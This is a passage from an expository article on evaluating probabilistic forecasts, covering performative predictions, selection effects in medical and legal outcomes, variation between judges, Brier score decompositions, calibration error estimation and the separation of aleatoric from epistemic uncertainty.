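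Asking for forecasts under several treatments creates another difficulty, because the evaluator sees only the outcome of the treatment the doctor chose. Suppose treatment X gives a 70% chance of survival and treatment Y gives 5%, and the doctor picks whichever has the better forecast. A forecaster who reports both honestly has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. One who falsely gives X a 0% chance steers the doctor to Y and has an expected score of 0.0475, and the false forecast is never tested because the patient doesn't receive X.

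Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, prove that ordinary proper scores generally fail when forecasts influence events, even if the forecasts are conditional on the action taken. One of their remedies rewards the forecaster according to how good the outcome is for the decision-maker. Another scores only the gap between the forecast and the true probability, so that a forecaster gains nothing by making events more predictable. This remedy requires repeated outcomes under the same conditions, because a single yes-or-no outcome can't provide an unbiased estimate of the squared gap.

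Hospitals can avoid some of this by running a tool with its forecasts hidden from staff. The scores then describe risk under usual care. To learn whether showing the forecasts helps patients, Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole wards or hospitals to use the tool or go without it. Such trials are slow and expensive, and they measure the combined effect of the forecasts and the staff's response rather than whether a forecast of 0.7 was correct.

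### Recent tests of AI prognosis

Delphi-2M is a small model, built like a language model, that predicts a person's next diagnosis and when it will come. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on the records of 402,799 people in the UK Biobank, a large volunteer study. They tested it on 100,639 other participants and on registry data covering 1.93 million Danes. In the British validation data, the average AUC across diseases was about 0.76, and it fell to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. The predicted rates closely matched the observed number of cases within five-year age bands.

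Those results are good for groups, but individual futures were still hard to predict. In simulations of people's lives from age 60, the model got 17% of diagnoses right in the first year and less than 14% after twenty years. Predictions based only on age and sex got 12 to 13% right. For diabetes, the model did worse than a single blood test that doctors already use.

General-purpose language models can also make prognoses. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026), Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Thinking and two intensive-care specialists the records of 216 patients with bleeding around the brain. The model and the specialists estimated each patient's risk of a later loss of blood supply to the brain, using data from day 1, then days 1 and 3, then days 1, 3 and 5. A panel that hadn't seen the predictions could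 determine the outcome for 201 patients, 60 of whom had the complication.

The model's AUC was between 0.703 and 0.747, and the specialists' were between 0.712 and 0.764. The model's Brier score was between 0.183 and 0.189. Predicting the group's actual rate of 29.9% for all 201 patients would have scored 0.210, so the model improved on that score by 10 to 13%. About a quarter of the predictions it reported high confidence in were wrong. Its answers hardly changed when the researchers repeated the questions, so consistency did not indicate accuracy.

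This study has some of the problems described above. It left out 13 patients who died or were declared brain-dead before day 5, and these patients were much sicker than the rest. Some of the others had already developed the complication when the later predictions were made. When the researchers excluded this second group as well, much of the apparent benefit of extra data disappeared.

### Disputes that never reach a ruling

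A legal prediction may never be checked against a trial result because the case ends first, much as a prognosis may go unchecked when a patient leaves early. Only around 1% of civil cases in American federal courts reach a trial. Judges decide or dismiss some of the others, but many settle. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the cases that reach trial differ from the rest because they are mostly close ones, in which the two sides disagree about who will win. In their account, when the law and the facts clearly favour one side, both sides can foresee the result and settle to save the cost of a trial.

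In 80 of 100 hypothetical disputes, one side has a 90% chance of winning, and the other 20 are even. If all of them went to trial, a perfect forecaster would have an expected Brier score of 0.122. If nine in ten of the clear cases and half of the even ones settle, 8 clear cases and 10 even ones go to trial, and the same forecaster's expected score is a worse 0.179. A tool can therefore look worse at trial than it would across all disputes. Evaluators comparing two tools need to test them on the same cases, or at least on cases selected in the same way.

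Priest and Klein's model also predicts that, when both sides have equal stakes, plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches 50% as the two sides get better at foreseeing the result. Actual rates often differ. According to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, plaintiffs won 56% of general civil trials in state courts in 2005 but only about 23% of medical malpractice trials. Unequal stakes could explain part of the gap, since a doctor's reputation may be worth more than the damages. Trial records therefore don't show the chance of winning a typical dispute, and one can't assume that the cases missing from them were balanced.

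Bail decisions filter outcomes more severely. A tool may predict whether defendants will miss their court date, but only those whom a judge releases can miss it. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using cases from New York City, where judges see broadly similar defendants but release different shares of them. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released and had an algorithm choose the riskiest of them to jail, until the release rate matched a stricter judge's. They knew how everyone in this group had behaved after release, so they could compare the algorithm's choices with the stricter judge's results.

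They also ran a simulation that estimated the missing outcomes of jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records. It suggested that the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. That figure is less reliable than the comparison between judges, because a judge may have jailed someone over something in the courtroom that isn't in the file. Released defendants with similar files might then be a poor guide.

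### Predicting court rulings

When a court does rule, the base rate is the first benchmark for a prediction. The US Supreme Court has in recent decades reversed roughly two-thirds of the decisions it reviews, so always predicting a reversal would be right about that often. For the term that began in 2002, Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared a simple statistical model with legal experts, all predicting before the rulings. The model got 75% of the outcomes right and the experts 59%. The model's lead over the experts was large, but with 68 cases, its lead over a two-thirds success rate was only five or six rulings.

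Daniel Katz and colleagues (2017) extended this approach to almost two centuries of Supreme Court decisions, predicting each case from earlier information. They predicted 70.2% of case outcomes correctly. Over the most recent century, they beat a strong baseline by nearly 5%.

Some higher scores come from easier tests. In 2016, Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported 79% accuracy on European Court of Human Rights cases, split evenly between violations and non-violations. But their text came from the published judgments, and the court writes its summary of the facts knowing how the case ended. Masha Medvedeva and colleagues (2020) averaged 75% on that court's cases, but only 58 to 68% when they trained on older cases and predicted later ones. They got 65% using only the judges' surnames. In a 2023 survey of more than 150 papers on predicting judgments, Medvedeva and Pauline McBride concluded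 that only about 7% actually tried to forecast a decision.

With modern language models, the ruling itself may also be in the training data. Good legal reasoning may not make a model good at predicting judges, either. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed. The judges had done the opposite, and prompting did little to make the model behave more like them. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but the distinction still matters because an evaluation could penalize a tool for giving the legally better answer.

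Most of these results are also only accuracy figures, which can't reveal overconfidence.

### How much depends on the judge

Many rulings depend partly on which judge happens to be assigned, and a forecaster can't be blamed for failing to predict a chance assignment. The clearest evidence of this dependence comes from giving several judges the same file. In 1974, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge reported the sentences that 50 federal judges would have given the same 20 defendants. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison with no fine to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether to send the defendant to prison.

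In a later survey, 208 federal judges chose sentences for 16 invented cases. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein calculate from the results in *Noise* (2021) that two randomly chosen judges would differ by 3.8 years on average for the same case, when the average sentence was seven years. The judges saw identical cases, so differences between defendants can't explain the gap. But they were reading summaries, no plea bargain limited their choices, and nobody would go to prison.

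Real decisions avoid that weakness and introduce another. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared asylum decisions within the same courts. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Suppose an applicant is equally likely to get either judge. Before the assignment, the best forecast is 46.5%, with an expected Brier score of 0.249. Once the forecaster knows the judge, the expected score falls to 0.077. Most of the uncertainty was about the name on the courtroom door. (These two judges are extremes, so a typical pair would matter much less.)

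The two judges may differ partly because they heard different cases. Applicants from one country can have very different stories, and only some have lawyers. Random assignment removes much of this problem by making caseloads similar on average. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) used it to compare federal judges in 1986 and 1987. They estimated that two typical judges' average sentences differed by 17%, or 4.9 months. After sentencing guidelines took effect, the difference fell to 11%, or 3.9 months.

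That is far below the 3.8 years in the survey, partly because real sentences were shorter and partly because disagreements can cancel out in averages. Two judges who each grant half of their asylum claims have the same grant rate, but they could disagree about every claim. Differences in average rates can therefore understate the judge's influence when caseloads are similar and overstate it when caseloads differ.

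Disagreement may also reflect real information that only one decision-maker noticed. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a test for this and applied it to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with internal bleeding. They paired patients with nearly identical records and randomly swapped the doctors' decisions within pairs. If the decisions had contained no useful information beyond the records, swapping them would usually have made little difference to how well they matched the patients' later needs. The original decisions matched better, so the doctors were using information that the standard risk score didn't capture, even though the score was arguably more accurate overall.

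The same test could work for bail, where a released defendant either appears in court or doesn't. It is harder to use for asylum or sentencing, since no later event shows which ruling was right. Still, some influences on rulings plainly carry no information about the case. Alur and colleagues cite a finding by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan (2018) that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences after unexpected losses by the state university's football team.

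Random assignment of judges limits how confident a legal tool should be. Suppose an appeal goes to three judges drawn at random from a court of eight, and five of the eight would side with the appellant. Of the 56 possible panels, 40 have a majority for the appellant, so the chance of winning is 71%. Even a tool that could predict all eight votes perfectly should assign a 71% chance before the draw. A forecast of 95% would be overconfident even if the appellant won.

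## Dividing an average score into chance and avoidable error

An average Brier score depends on how unpredictable the events were as well as on how good the forecasts were. For one event, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², as shown earlier. Over many events, it is

mean of q(1 − q) + mean of (p − q)².

A forecaster who knew every true probability would still average the mean of q(1 − q), so this is a floor. The mean of (p − q)² is avoidable error. (A real average also contains luck.)

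A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing the floor. Suppose a tool averages 0.20. If every event had a 75% chance, the floor was 0.1875, and the tool could have scored 0.20 by forecasting 64% each time, a fairly small error. If every event had a 95% chance, the floor was 0.0475, and the tool could have got the same score by forecasting 56%. For fair coin flips the floor is 0.25, so a long-run average of 0.20 would suggest that the tool had access to the answers.

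### Miscalibration and missing information

Suppose an AI forecasts many appeals. Half have a 90% chance of success and half have a 50% chance, but the AI can't tell them apart and says 70% for all of them. About 70% succeed, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its expected score is 0.21. The floor is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, or 0.17. The remaining 0.04 comes from missing information, because every forecast is 0.2 away from the true probability, and 0.2 squared is 0.04.

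*Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (Kull and Flach, 2015) calls the loss from missing information *grouping loss*, because the forecaster has grouped together cases with different probabilities. To separate it from miscalibration, consider all the cases that received the same report p, where q is each case's true probability and c is the average of q across the group. The group's average of (p − q)² equals (p − c)² plus the average of (c − q)², because the cross term averages to zero. The expected score is then the sum of the floor, the mean of (c − q)² for missing information, and the mean of (p − c)² for miscalibration.

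| Reports for the 90% and 50% appeals | Floor | Missing information | Miscalibration | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |
| 0.95 and 0.70 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.191 |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.210 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.0625 | 0.2725 |

The AI that gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70 is overconfident, but it still scores better than the calibrated AI that gives 0.70 for everything. Its error is also easier to fix, because an evaluator with enough past outcomes can relabel its 0.95s as 0.90 and its 0.70s as 0.50. Relabelling can't help the other AI, which needs to learn to tell the appeals apart.

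Kull and Flach prove that the split works for every strictly proper score. Under log loss, for example, the AI that always says 0.70 has an expected score of 0.611, of which 0.509 is the floor and 0.102 is missing information. They also show that knowing only the overall success rate is enough to remove part of the miscalibration. Shifting every report by the gap between the average report and that rate never worsens the expected Brier score, though it can push some reports above 1 or below 0. For the AI that always says 0.95, this shift would remove all the miscalibration.

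The line between chance and missing information depends on the information that defines q. In the asylum example, the floor was 0.249 before the court assigned a judge and 0.077 afterwards. A tool that ignores the judge's name makes no avoidable error before the assignment but a large one after it.

Comparing cases that received similar reports can sometimes reveal missing information that calibration checks can't detect. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) use a decision tree to divide such cases by their other features. Appeals given a 70% chance of success, for example, might split into contract disputes that usually succeed and employment disputes that succeed half the time. They build the tree on half the data and measure the event rates on the other half. After corrections for sampling noise and for lumping similar reports together, the differences between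 the rates give a minimum for the grouping loss. The true loss may be larger because the tree can miss differences.

They tried this on 15 image classifiers. Most had substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual renditions of familiar objects, and recalibrating them didn't reduce it. The researchers found little or none on ordinary photographs. A language model that sorted questions by topic also had grouping loss on topics it hadn't trained on, but showed no sign of it on the others. So good calibration on familiar cases is weak evidence that a model can tell unfamiliar ones apart.

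### Murphy's reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Evaluators can't calculate the three-part split from outcomes alone, because it contains q. In 1973 Allan Murphy published a version that needs only forecasts and outcomes. Group the forecasts by their stated value, let o be the share of events that happened in a group, and let b be the share that happened overall. Then the average Brier score is

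mean of (p − o)² − mean of (o − b)² + b(1 − b).

Murphy called these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones, and has nothing to do with settling a question. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by stating the overall rate every time.

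For the appeals, uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The AI that always says 0.70 has no resolution and scores 0.21. The AI that says 0.90 and 0.50 has a resolution of 0.04 and scores 0.17, so the floor must be below 0.21. The gap between uncertainty and the floor is the sum of resolution, which measures the information a forecaster used, and grouping loss, which measures the information it missed. Outcomes alone can show resolution but not grouping loss.

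The split can still explain a bad score. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, applied a closely related version to rain forecasts for 86 days in Niamey, the capital of Niger:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather model | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Same model after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
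| Past climate | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Purely statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The European model scored worse than a constant forecast of the overall rate of rainy days, although it separated wet days from dry ones better than the climate forecast did. Removing all its miscalibration would have lowered its score to 0.200, but that figure relies on hindsight about the same 86 days. The statistical correction actually applied lowered the score only to 0.232, because it reduced the forecasts' discrimination as well as their miscalibration.

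Murphy's terms suit repeated questions such as "Will it rain tomorrow?" better than a mixture of elections, wars and share prices. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the overall rate of "Yes" means little when the wording of each question decides which answer counts as Yes. For example, if a forecaster gives each of 100 events a probability of 0.7 and about 70 of them happen, uncertainty is about 0.21 and resolution is about zero. If the evaluator rewrites half the questions to ask whether the event will *not* happen, the forecaster says 0.3 for those. Uncertainty rises to 0.25 and resolution to 0.04, while the score stays at 0.21. Merkle and Hartman suggest averaging the terms over many possible ways of labelling the answers.

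Frank Yates's split compares the average and spread of the forecasts with those of the outcomes, and it doesn't require grouping. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) rewrites it as three non-negative terms, one of which is the squared difference between the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes. This term is zero for a clairvoyant, but treating it as a fault in anyone else would encourage overconfidence. If the AI that correctly says 0.90 and 0.50 switched to 1.00 and 0.40, the term would fall from 0.067 to 0.025, but the expected Brier score would worsen from 0.17 to 0.18.

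### Measuring calibration error

A *reliability diagram* shows calibration as a graph. The evaluator sorts forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots each bin's average forecast against the share of its events that happened. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration. Overconfident forecasts produce points below the diagonal at the high end and above it at the low end. The *expected calibration error* is the points' average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Turtel and colleagues use ten bins for their language models.

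The diagram can change with the number of bins. For one set of the Niamey forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues got drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins.

Wide bins can hide errors. If events happen 78% of the time after a forecast of 72%, and 72% of the time after an equal number of forecasts of 78%, a bin that holds both shows no error. In narrow bins, luck looks like miscalibration because each bin holds few outcomes. Sorting 100 perfectly calibrated forecasts, all close to 0.7, into ten bins of ten gives an expected calibration error that averages about 0.11. With 10,000 forecasts in the same ten bins, it would average about 0.01. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that when every forecast has its own bin, the reliability term equals the entire Brier score.

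In the Kalshi comparison described earlier, Llama-4-Scout's calibration error was 0.009 lower than the market's. With 1,367 events spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated forecaster an error of about 0.03, so the difference is weak evidence that the model was better calibrated.

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the number of bins that minimises the bias grows with the sample size. But the best number also depends on the true calibration curve, which the evaluator of a real system doesn't know.

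Dimitriadis and colleagues derive the bins from the data, assuming that events given higher forecasts happen at least as often as those given lower ones. Their method sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and merges neighbours whenever the event rate falls from one to the next. Suppose forecasts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have the outcomes No, Yes, No and Yes. The method merges the middle two and gives recalibrated probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Miscalibration is the original Brier score minus the score of the recalibrated forecasts, here 0.20 − 0.125, or 0.075. The method removes the arbitrary choice of bins, but it still fits the luck in a small sample, as it does here by assigning probabilities of 0 and 1 on the basis of one outcome each.

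Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, fit a recalibration of the forecasts on some of the cases and score it on the rest. If it improves the score on the rest, the original forecasts were miscalibrated. A poor recalibration can only lower the estimate of miscalibration on average, so the method tends to understate the problem. It can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

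The researchers tested 17 estimators on 176 yes-or-no classifiers, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true calibration error. Most methods that fitted and measured on the same cases overestimated the average absolute error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for the versions that fitted and measured on separate cases. The default version typically recovered 84% of the absolute error, but only 37% of the squared error that forms part of the Brier score. For absolute error, ordinary binning with fifteen bins of equal numbers of forecasts was statistically tied with the default version. The test sets had between 915 and 10,177 cases, so these results don't show how well any of the methods works on a hundred forecasting questions.

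### Bias, information and noise

A miscalibrated forecaster may be overconfident or merely erratic. Suppose an AI forecasts many events that each have a 70% chance, and its forecast is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 at random. Only 70% of the events it rates at 0.8 happen, which looks like overconfidence. Prompting the AI several times about each event and averaging the answers would fix most of the problem, but it wouldn't help with an AI that always gives 0.8.

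Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, developed a statistical model that separates such causes. The model assumes that an event happens if the total of many hidden influences is high enough. *Information* is how much of the relevant influences the forecaster picks up. *Noise* is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. *Bias* is a general tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low.

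The researchers applied the model to four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training forecasters in probability, putting them in teams and identifying the most talented all improved accuracy, and *Bias, Information, Noise* attributes a surprisingly large share of the gains to reduced noise. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), by the same researchers, reports that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and extract more information.

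These quantities are estimates that depend on the model's assumption that the hidden influences follow bell curves. When Turtel and colleagues used the model, the three parts added up to the improvement the model implies, which differs slightly from the improvement in the actual Brier scores.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

As the appeals showed, repeating the overall rate is enough for calibration. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that even a forecaster who knows nothing, including the overall rate, can become calibrated in the long run, whatever happens.

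The method uses past errors to choose the next forecast. Suppose it has rained on more than 60% of the days when the forecaster said 60%, and on fewer than 70% of the days when the forecaster said 70%. Today the forecaster picks 60% or 70% at random. Whether or not it rains, one choice would reduce a past error and the other would increase one, and with the right odds these effects roughly cancel. The choice must be random because an opponent could defeat a fixed method by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. An AI that must forecast a thousand questions before any of them resolves can't use this method, because it gets no feedback.

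Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem also affects other tests based on a finite record of forecasts and outcomes. If a test almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are, someone who knows nothing can also almost always pass it by randomising their forecasts.

These results are about passing a test, not getting the best score. If the appeals arrived in random order, the ignorant forecaster would end up forecasting about 70% each time and average a score of about 0.21, while an informed forecaster could average 0.17. Given enough outcomes, an evaluator who sees both forecasters on the same cases can tell them apart. An evaluator who sees only one forecaster and has no idea of the lowest achievable average can't tell whether 0.21 is good.

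Later work looked for conditions under which a test can succeed. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) showed that a test can work if the tester can rule out certain theories about the data in advance. Nabil Al-Najjar and colleagues (2010) studied cases in which an informed forecaster eventually has enough data to predict precisely. Federico Echenique and Eran Shmaya (2007) set the more modest goal of protecting the decision-maker from harmful forecasts without identifying who is informed.

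*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) defines expertise as the ability to find things out. It cites evidence from geopolitical tournaments that people who revised their forecasts more often also looked up more information and became more accurate over time, though their first forecasts were no better than other people's. The paper proposes a contract in which the forecaster receives a fee, names the outcome they consider least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens.

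One of their examples has two possible outcomes and two theories, each of which gives a different outcome a 75% chance. Someone who finds the theories equally plausible has a 50% chance of paying the penalty. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the right theory three times in four, which cuts that chance to 37.5%. If the fee is $45, the penalty is $100 and the pilot costs $5, the expert expects to gain $2.50, while a charlatan with the same beliefs expects to lose $5 and should refuse.

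An overconfident charlatan would still accept, because someone who wrongly thinks that one outcome has only a 30% chance expects to gain $15. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can deter all charlatans regardless of their beliefs, and that if experts can't gather information, no contract deters any charlatan. Their contract also requires that people care only about expected money and that the client knows roughly what research costs and how much it helps.

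### Estimating the floor

One outcome per case is not enough to prove that the floor is above zero, because the record would look the same if every true probability had been 0 or 1 and nobody had known which. Any estimate of the floor therefore needs a further assumption.

If the same case can produce several independent outcomes, half the rate at which they disagree estimates the floor, because two outcomes differ with probability 2q(1 − q). If two separate panels heard each of the appeals above, they would disagree on 34% of them, which gives the correct floor of 0.17. This assumes that the second hearing is just like the first and that neither panel influences the other. Giving several judges the same file comes close to meeting these conditions, but the method can't be used for elections or deaths because they happen only once.

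An evaluator can instead pair similar cases, assuming they have the same true probability. Any differences between them then count as chance, so the estimate of chance tends to be too high. For instance, pairing the appeals at random would give an estimate of 0.21.

The evaluator can also substitute the market price, m, for q and average m(1 − m). This assumes that prices are calibrated and reflect all the relevant information. If the market priced every appeal at 0.70, the estimate would be 0.21, which is too high because the price doesn't distinguish the two kinds of appeal. If it priced them all at 0.95, the estimate would be 0.0475, so low that even a perfect forecaster would look poor. In a simulation, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) compared ways of estimating a hidden probability. Market prices had the least variance and the most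 bias, while single outcomes had the reverse.

The best forecaster's score is an upper limit on the floor, since nobody using the same information can expect to score below the floor. Subtracting that forecaster's miscalibration, and any grouping loss found by Perez-Lebel and colleagues' method, lowers the limit. This assumes that the best forecaster had no extra information and wasn't lucky. In Niamey, the statistical model scored 0.206, which suggests that the floor is no higher than that, but luck could have lowered an average over only 86 days considerably.

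Sometimes part of the process is known. In the earlier example of three judges drawn from a court of eight, the appellant had a 71% chance of winning before the draw, so the floor is 0.204. That figure assumes the evaluator knows how each of the eight would vote. If their votes were also uncertain, the chance of winning and the floor would both be different.

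## Telling ignorance from randomness in a single case

An AI that gives an event a 50% chance may know that the event is a coin flip, or may know nothing about it. Suppose it gives a 50% chance to heads on the next toss of a fair coin, and to the claim that a sealed envelope contains a signed contract. No research could improve the coin forecast, but anyone who opened the envelope could replace the 50% with 0% or 100%.

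*Aleatoric uncertainty* remains even when you know the true probability, q, while *epistemic uncertainty* comes from not knowing q. The coin's uncertainty is all aleatoric, and the envelope's is all epistemic because its q is either 0 or 1. Both forecasts have an expected Brier score of 0.25, so you can't distinguish them by their scores, but the difference matters to a lawyer deciding whether to pay for more investigation.

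### The usual way to split uncertainty

To split its uncertainty, an AI has to say how likely each possible value of q is. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual definitions, which use entropy. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average probability. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the entropies at each possible q. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, called the *mutual information* between q and the outcome. It measures how much learning q would reduce uncertainty about the outcome, on average.

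| Belief about q | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Any value from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 0.5 or 0.9, equally likely | 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.102 |

The last row has the same numbers as the real mixture of appeals in the previous section, where 0.509 was the chance floor under log loss and 0.102 was the loss from missing information. Here they describe an AI's belief about one appeal, and the calculation doesn't test whether that belief is accurate.

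The third row looks odd because someone who has no idea what q is gets a much lower epistemic score than someone who is sure that q is 0 or 1. Sale and colleagues discuss a 2023 critique by Lisa Wimmer and colleagues, who listed properties that a good measure should have. One is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when every q is equally likely, though not everyone accepts this. Another is that it shouldn't change when a belief moves up or down the scale without spreading out. Entropy has neither property. For example, moving a belief split between 0.4 and 0.6 to one split between 0.8 and 1 raises its epistemic uncertainty from 0.020 to 0.075.

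Sale and colleagues propose variance instead, which gives 0.01 in both cases. For the appeals, variance splits the total of 0.21 into 0.17 for chance and 0.04 for ignorance, as the Brier score does.

### Why one outcome per case is not enough

In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) consider a model that can't tell apart a large group of X-rays of broken bones, and gives each bone a 50% chance of needing a cast. For each scan, q is the probability that a randomly chosen doctor would say the bone needs a cast. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous (q = 0.5), or every scan may be clear to doctors, with half needing a cast (q = 1) and half not (q = 0).

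If only one doctor labels each scan, the clear scans and the ambiguous scans both produce about half yeses and half noes, in no particular order. Any given list of labels is equally likely to come from either group, so collecting more scans doesn't help. A second independent opinion on each scan separates the groups quickly, because two doctors always agree on a clear scan but agree on an ambiguous one only half the time.

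| Group | Both yes | One of each | Both no | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scans (every q is 0.5) | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Clear scans (half 0, half 1) | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Appeals (half 0.5, half 0.9) | 53% | 34% | 13% | 0.04 |

The covariance of the two answers is the share of cases with two yeses, minus the share expected if the answers were unrelated across the group. A case's chance of two yeses is q², so the first share is the average of q² across the group. The second is the square of the average q. The difference between them is the variance of q. The covariance therefore measures how much q varies among cases that the AI treats as identical, even though nobody has observed q.

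This works only if the two answers are independent once q is fixed. Suppose the scans are all ambiguous, but the second doctor copies the first one's answer 20% of the time. The covariance is then 0.05, and the AI appears to be missing information that doesn't exist.

### No score on single outcomes rewards honest ignorance

An evaluator might instead ask the AI how ignorant it is. For an appeal, the AI could say that q is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The evaluator would then want a score that rewards an honest answer.

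No score based on one outcome can reliably distinguish ignorance from randomness. For any given report, a forecaster's expected score depends only on how likely they think a Yes is. Someone who is sure that q, the chance of a Yes, is 0.5 expects a Yes half the time, and so does someone who thinks q is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each report therefore has the same expected score for both. If one of them could maximize their expected score only by reporting honestly, the other would have to give that same report to maximize theirs, even though it would misstate their belief.

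Some training methods reward false certainty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, studied a common type of loss that scores each q the AI considers possible as if it were the forecast, then averages the results. If the AI truthfully reports that an appeal's q is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, its expected Brier loss is 0.25, but falsely reporting certainty that q is 0.7 would lower the loss to 0.21. A model trained this way on coin tosses would be just as certain after 7 heads in 10 tosses as after 70,000 in 100,000.

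Developers often add a penalty that pushes the model's distribution over q towards one where every q is equally likely. The weight on this penalty largely determines the model's reported uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues simulated this with a fair coin, measuring uncertainty on a scale from 0 (certainty about q) to 9.97 (every q equally likely). After ten tosses, the model's average uncertainty was 0 with a weight of 0.00001, 7.4 with a weight of 0.1, and 9.96 with a weight of 10. With a weight of 10, it was still 4.9 after 100,000 tosses.

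*On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), by the same researchers, concludes more generally that no loss seems to reward honest reports of epistemic uncertainty in the way that strictly proper scores reward honest probabilities. According to one theorem in the January 2023 version, no such loss is even proper under certain conditions. This claim is too strong, because the Brier score of the average probability meets those conditions and is proper. That score still doesn't reward honesty about ignorance, because it is the same for every belief with the same average.

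Their explanation is that the evaluator judges a belief about probabilities using only an outcome, never a probability. They infer that a model can learn to state its ignorance only if it starts from a prior, an assumption about which values of q are plausible. The stated ignorance depends partly on that assumption.

### Training a model on pairs

With two outcomes per case, the evaluator can score forecasts of the pair. Someone who is sure that q is 0.5 should give each of the four possible pairs a 25% chance. Someone who thinks q is equally likely to be 0 or 1 should give 50% to two yeses and 50% to two noes. These are different forecasts, so a strictly proper score can reward each person for honesty.

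Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method:

1. Collect two independent answers to each question, such as two doctors' opinions on each scan.
2. Train the model to predict the first answer from the question, and the second from the question and the first answer. The training loss is the log loss on the pair.
3. For a new question, take one of the model's own possible answers and feed it back as if an expert had given it. Record the probability that the model now gives to a second expert saying the same thing.
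4. Multiply the answer's original probability by the increase. The result estimates the variance of q.

The method needs pairs of answers for training, but it doesn't need a real second answer for a new question. For an ambiguous scan, a well-trained model gives a probability of 50% both before and after it is shown a yes, so the estimated variance is 0. For a clear scan that the model can't read, a yes raises its probability from 50% to 100%, and the estimate is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. For the appeals, the probability rises from 70% to 75.7%, and the estimate is 0.04. Johnson and colleagues compare the model to a student who peeks at someone else's answer, which doesn't help a student who already knows the subject.

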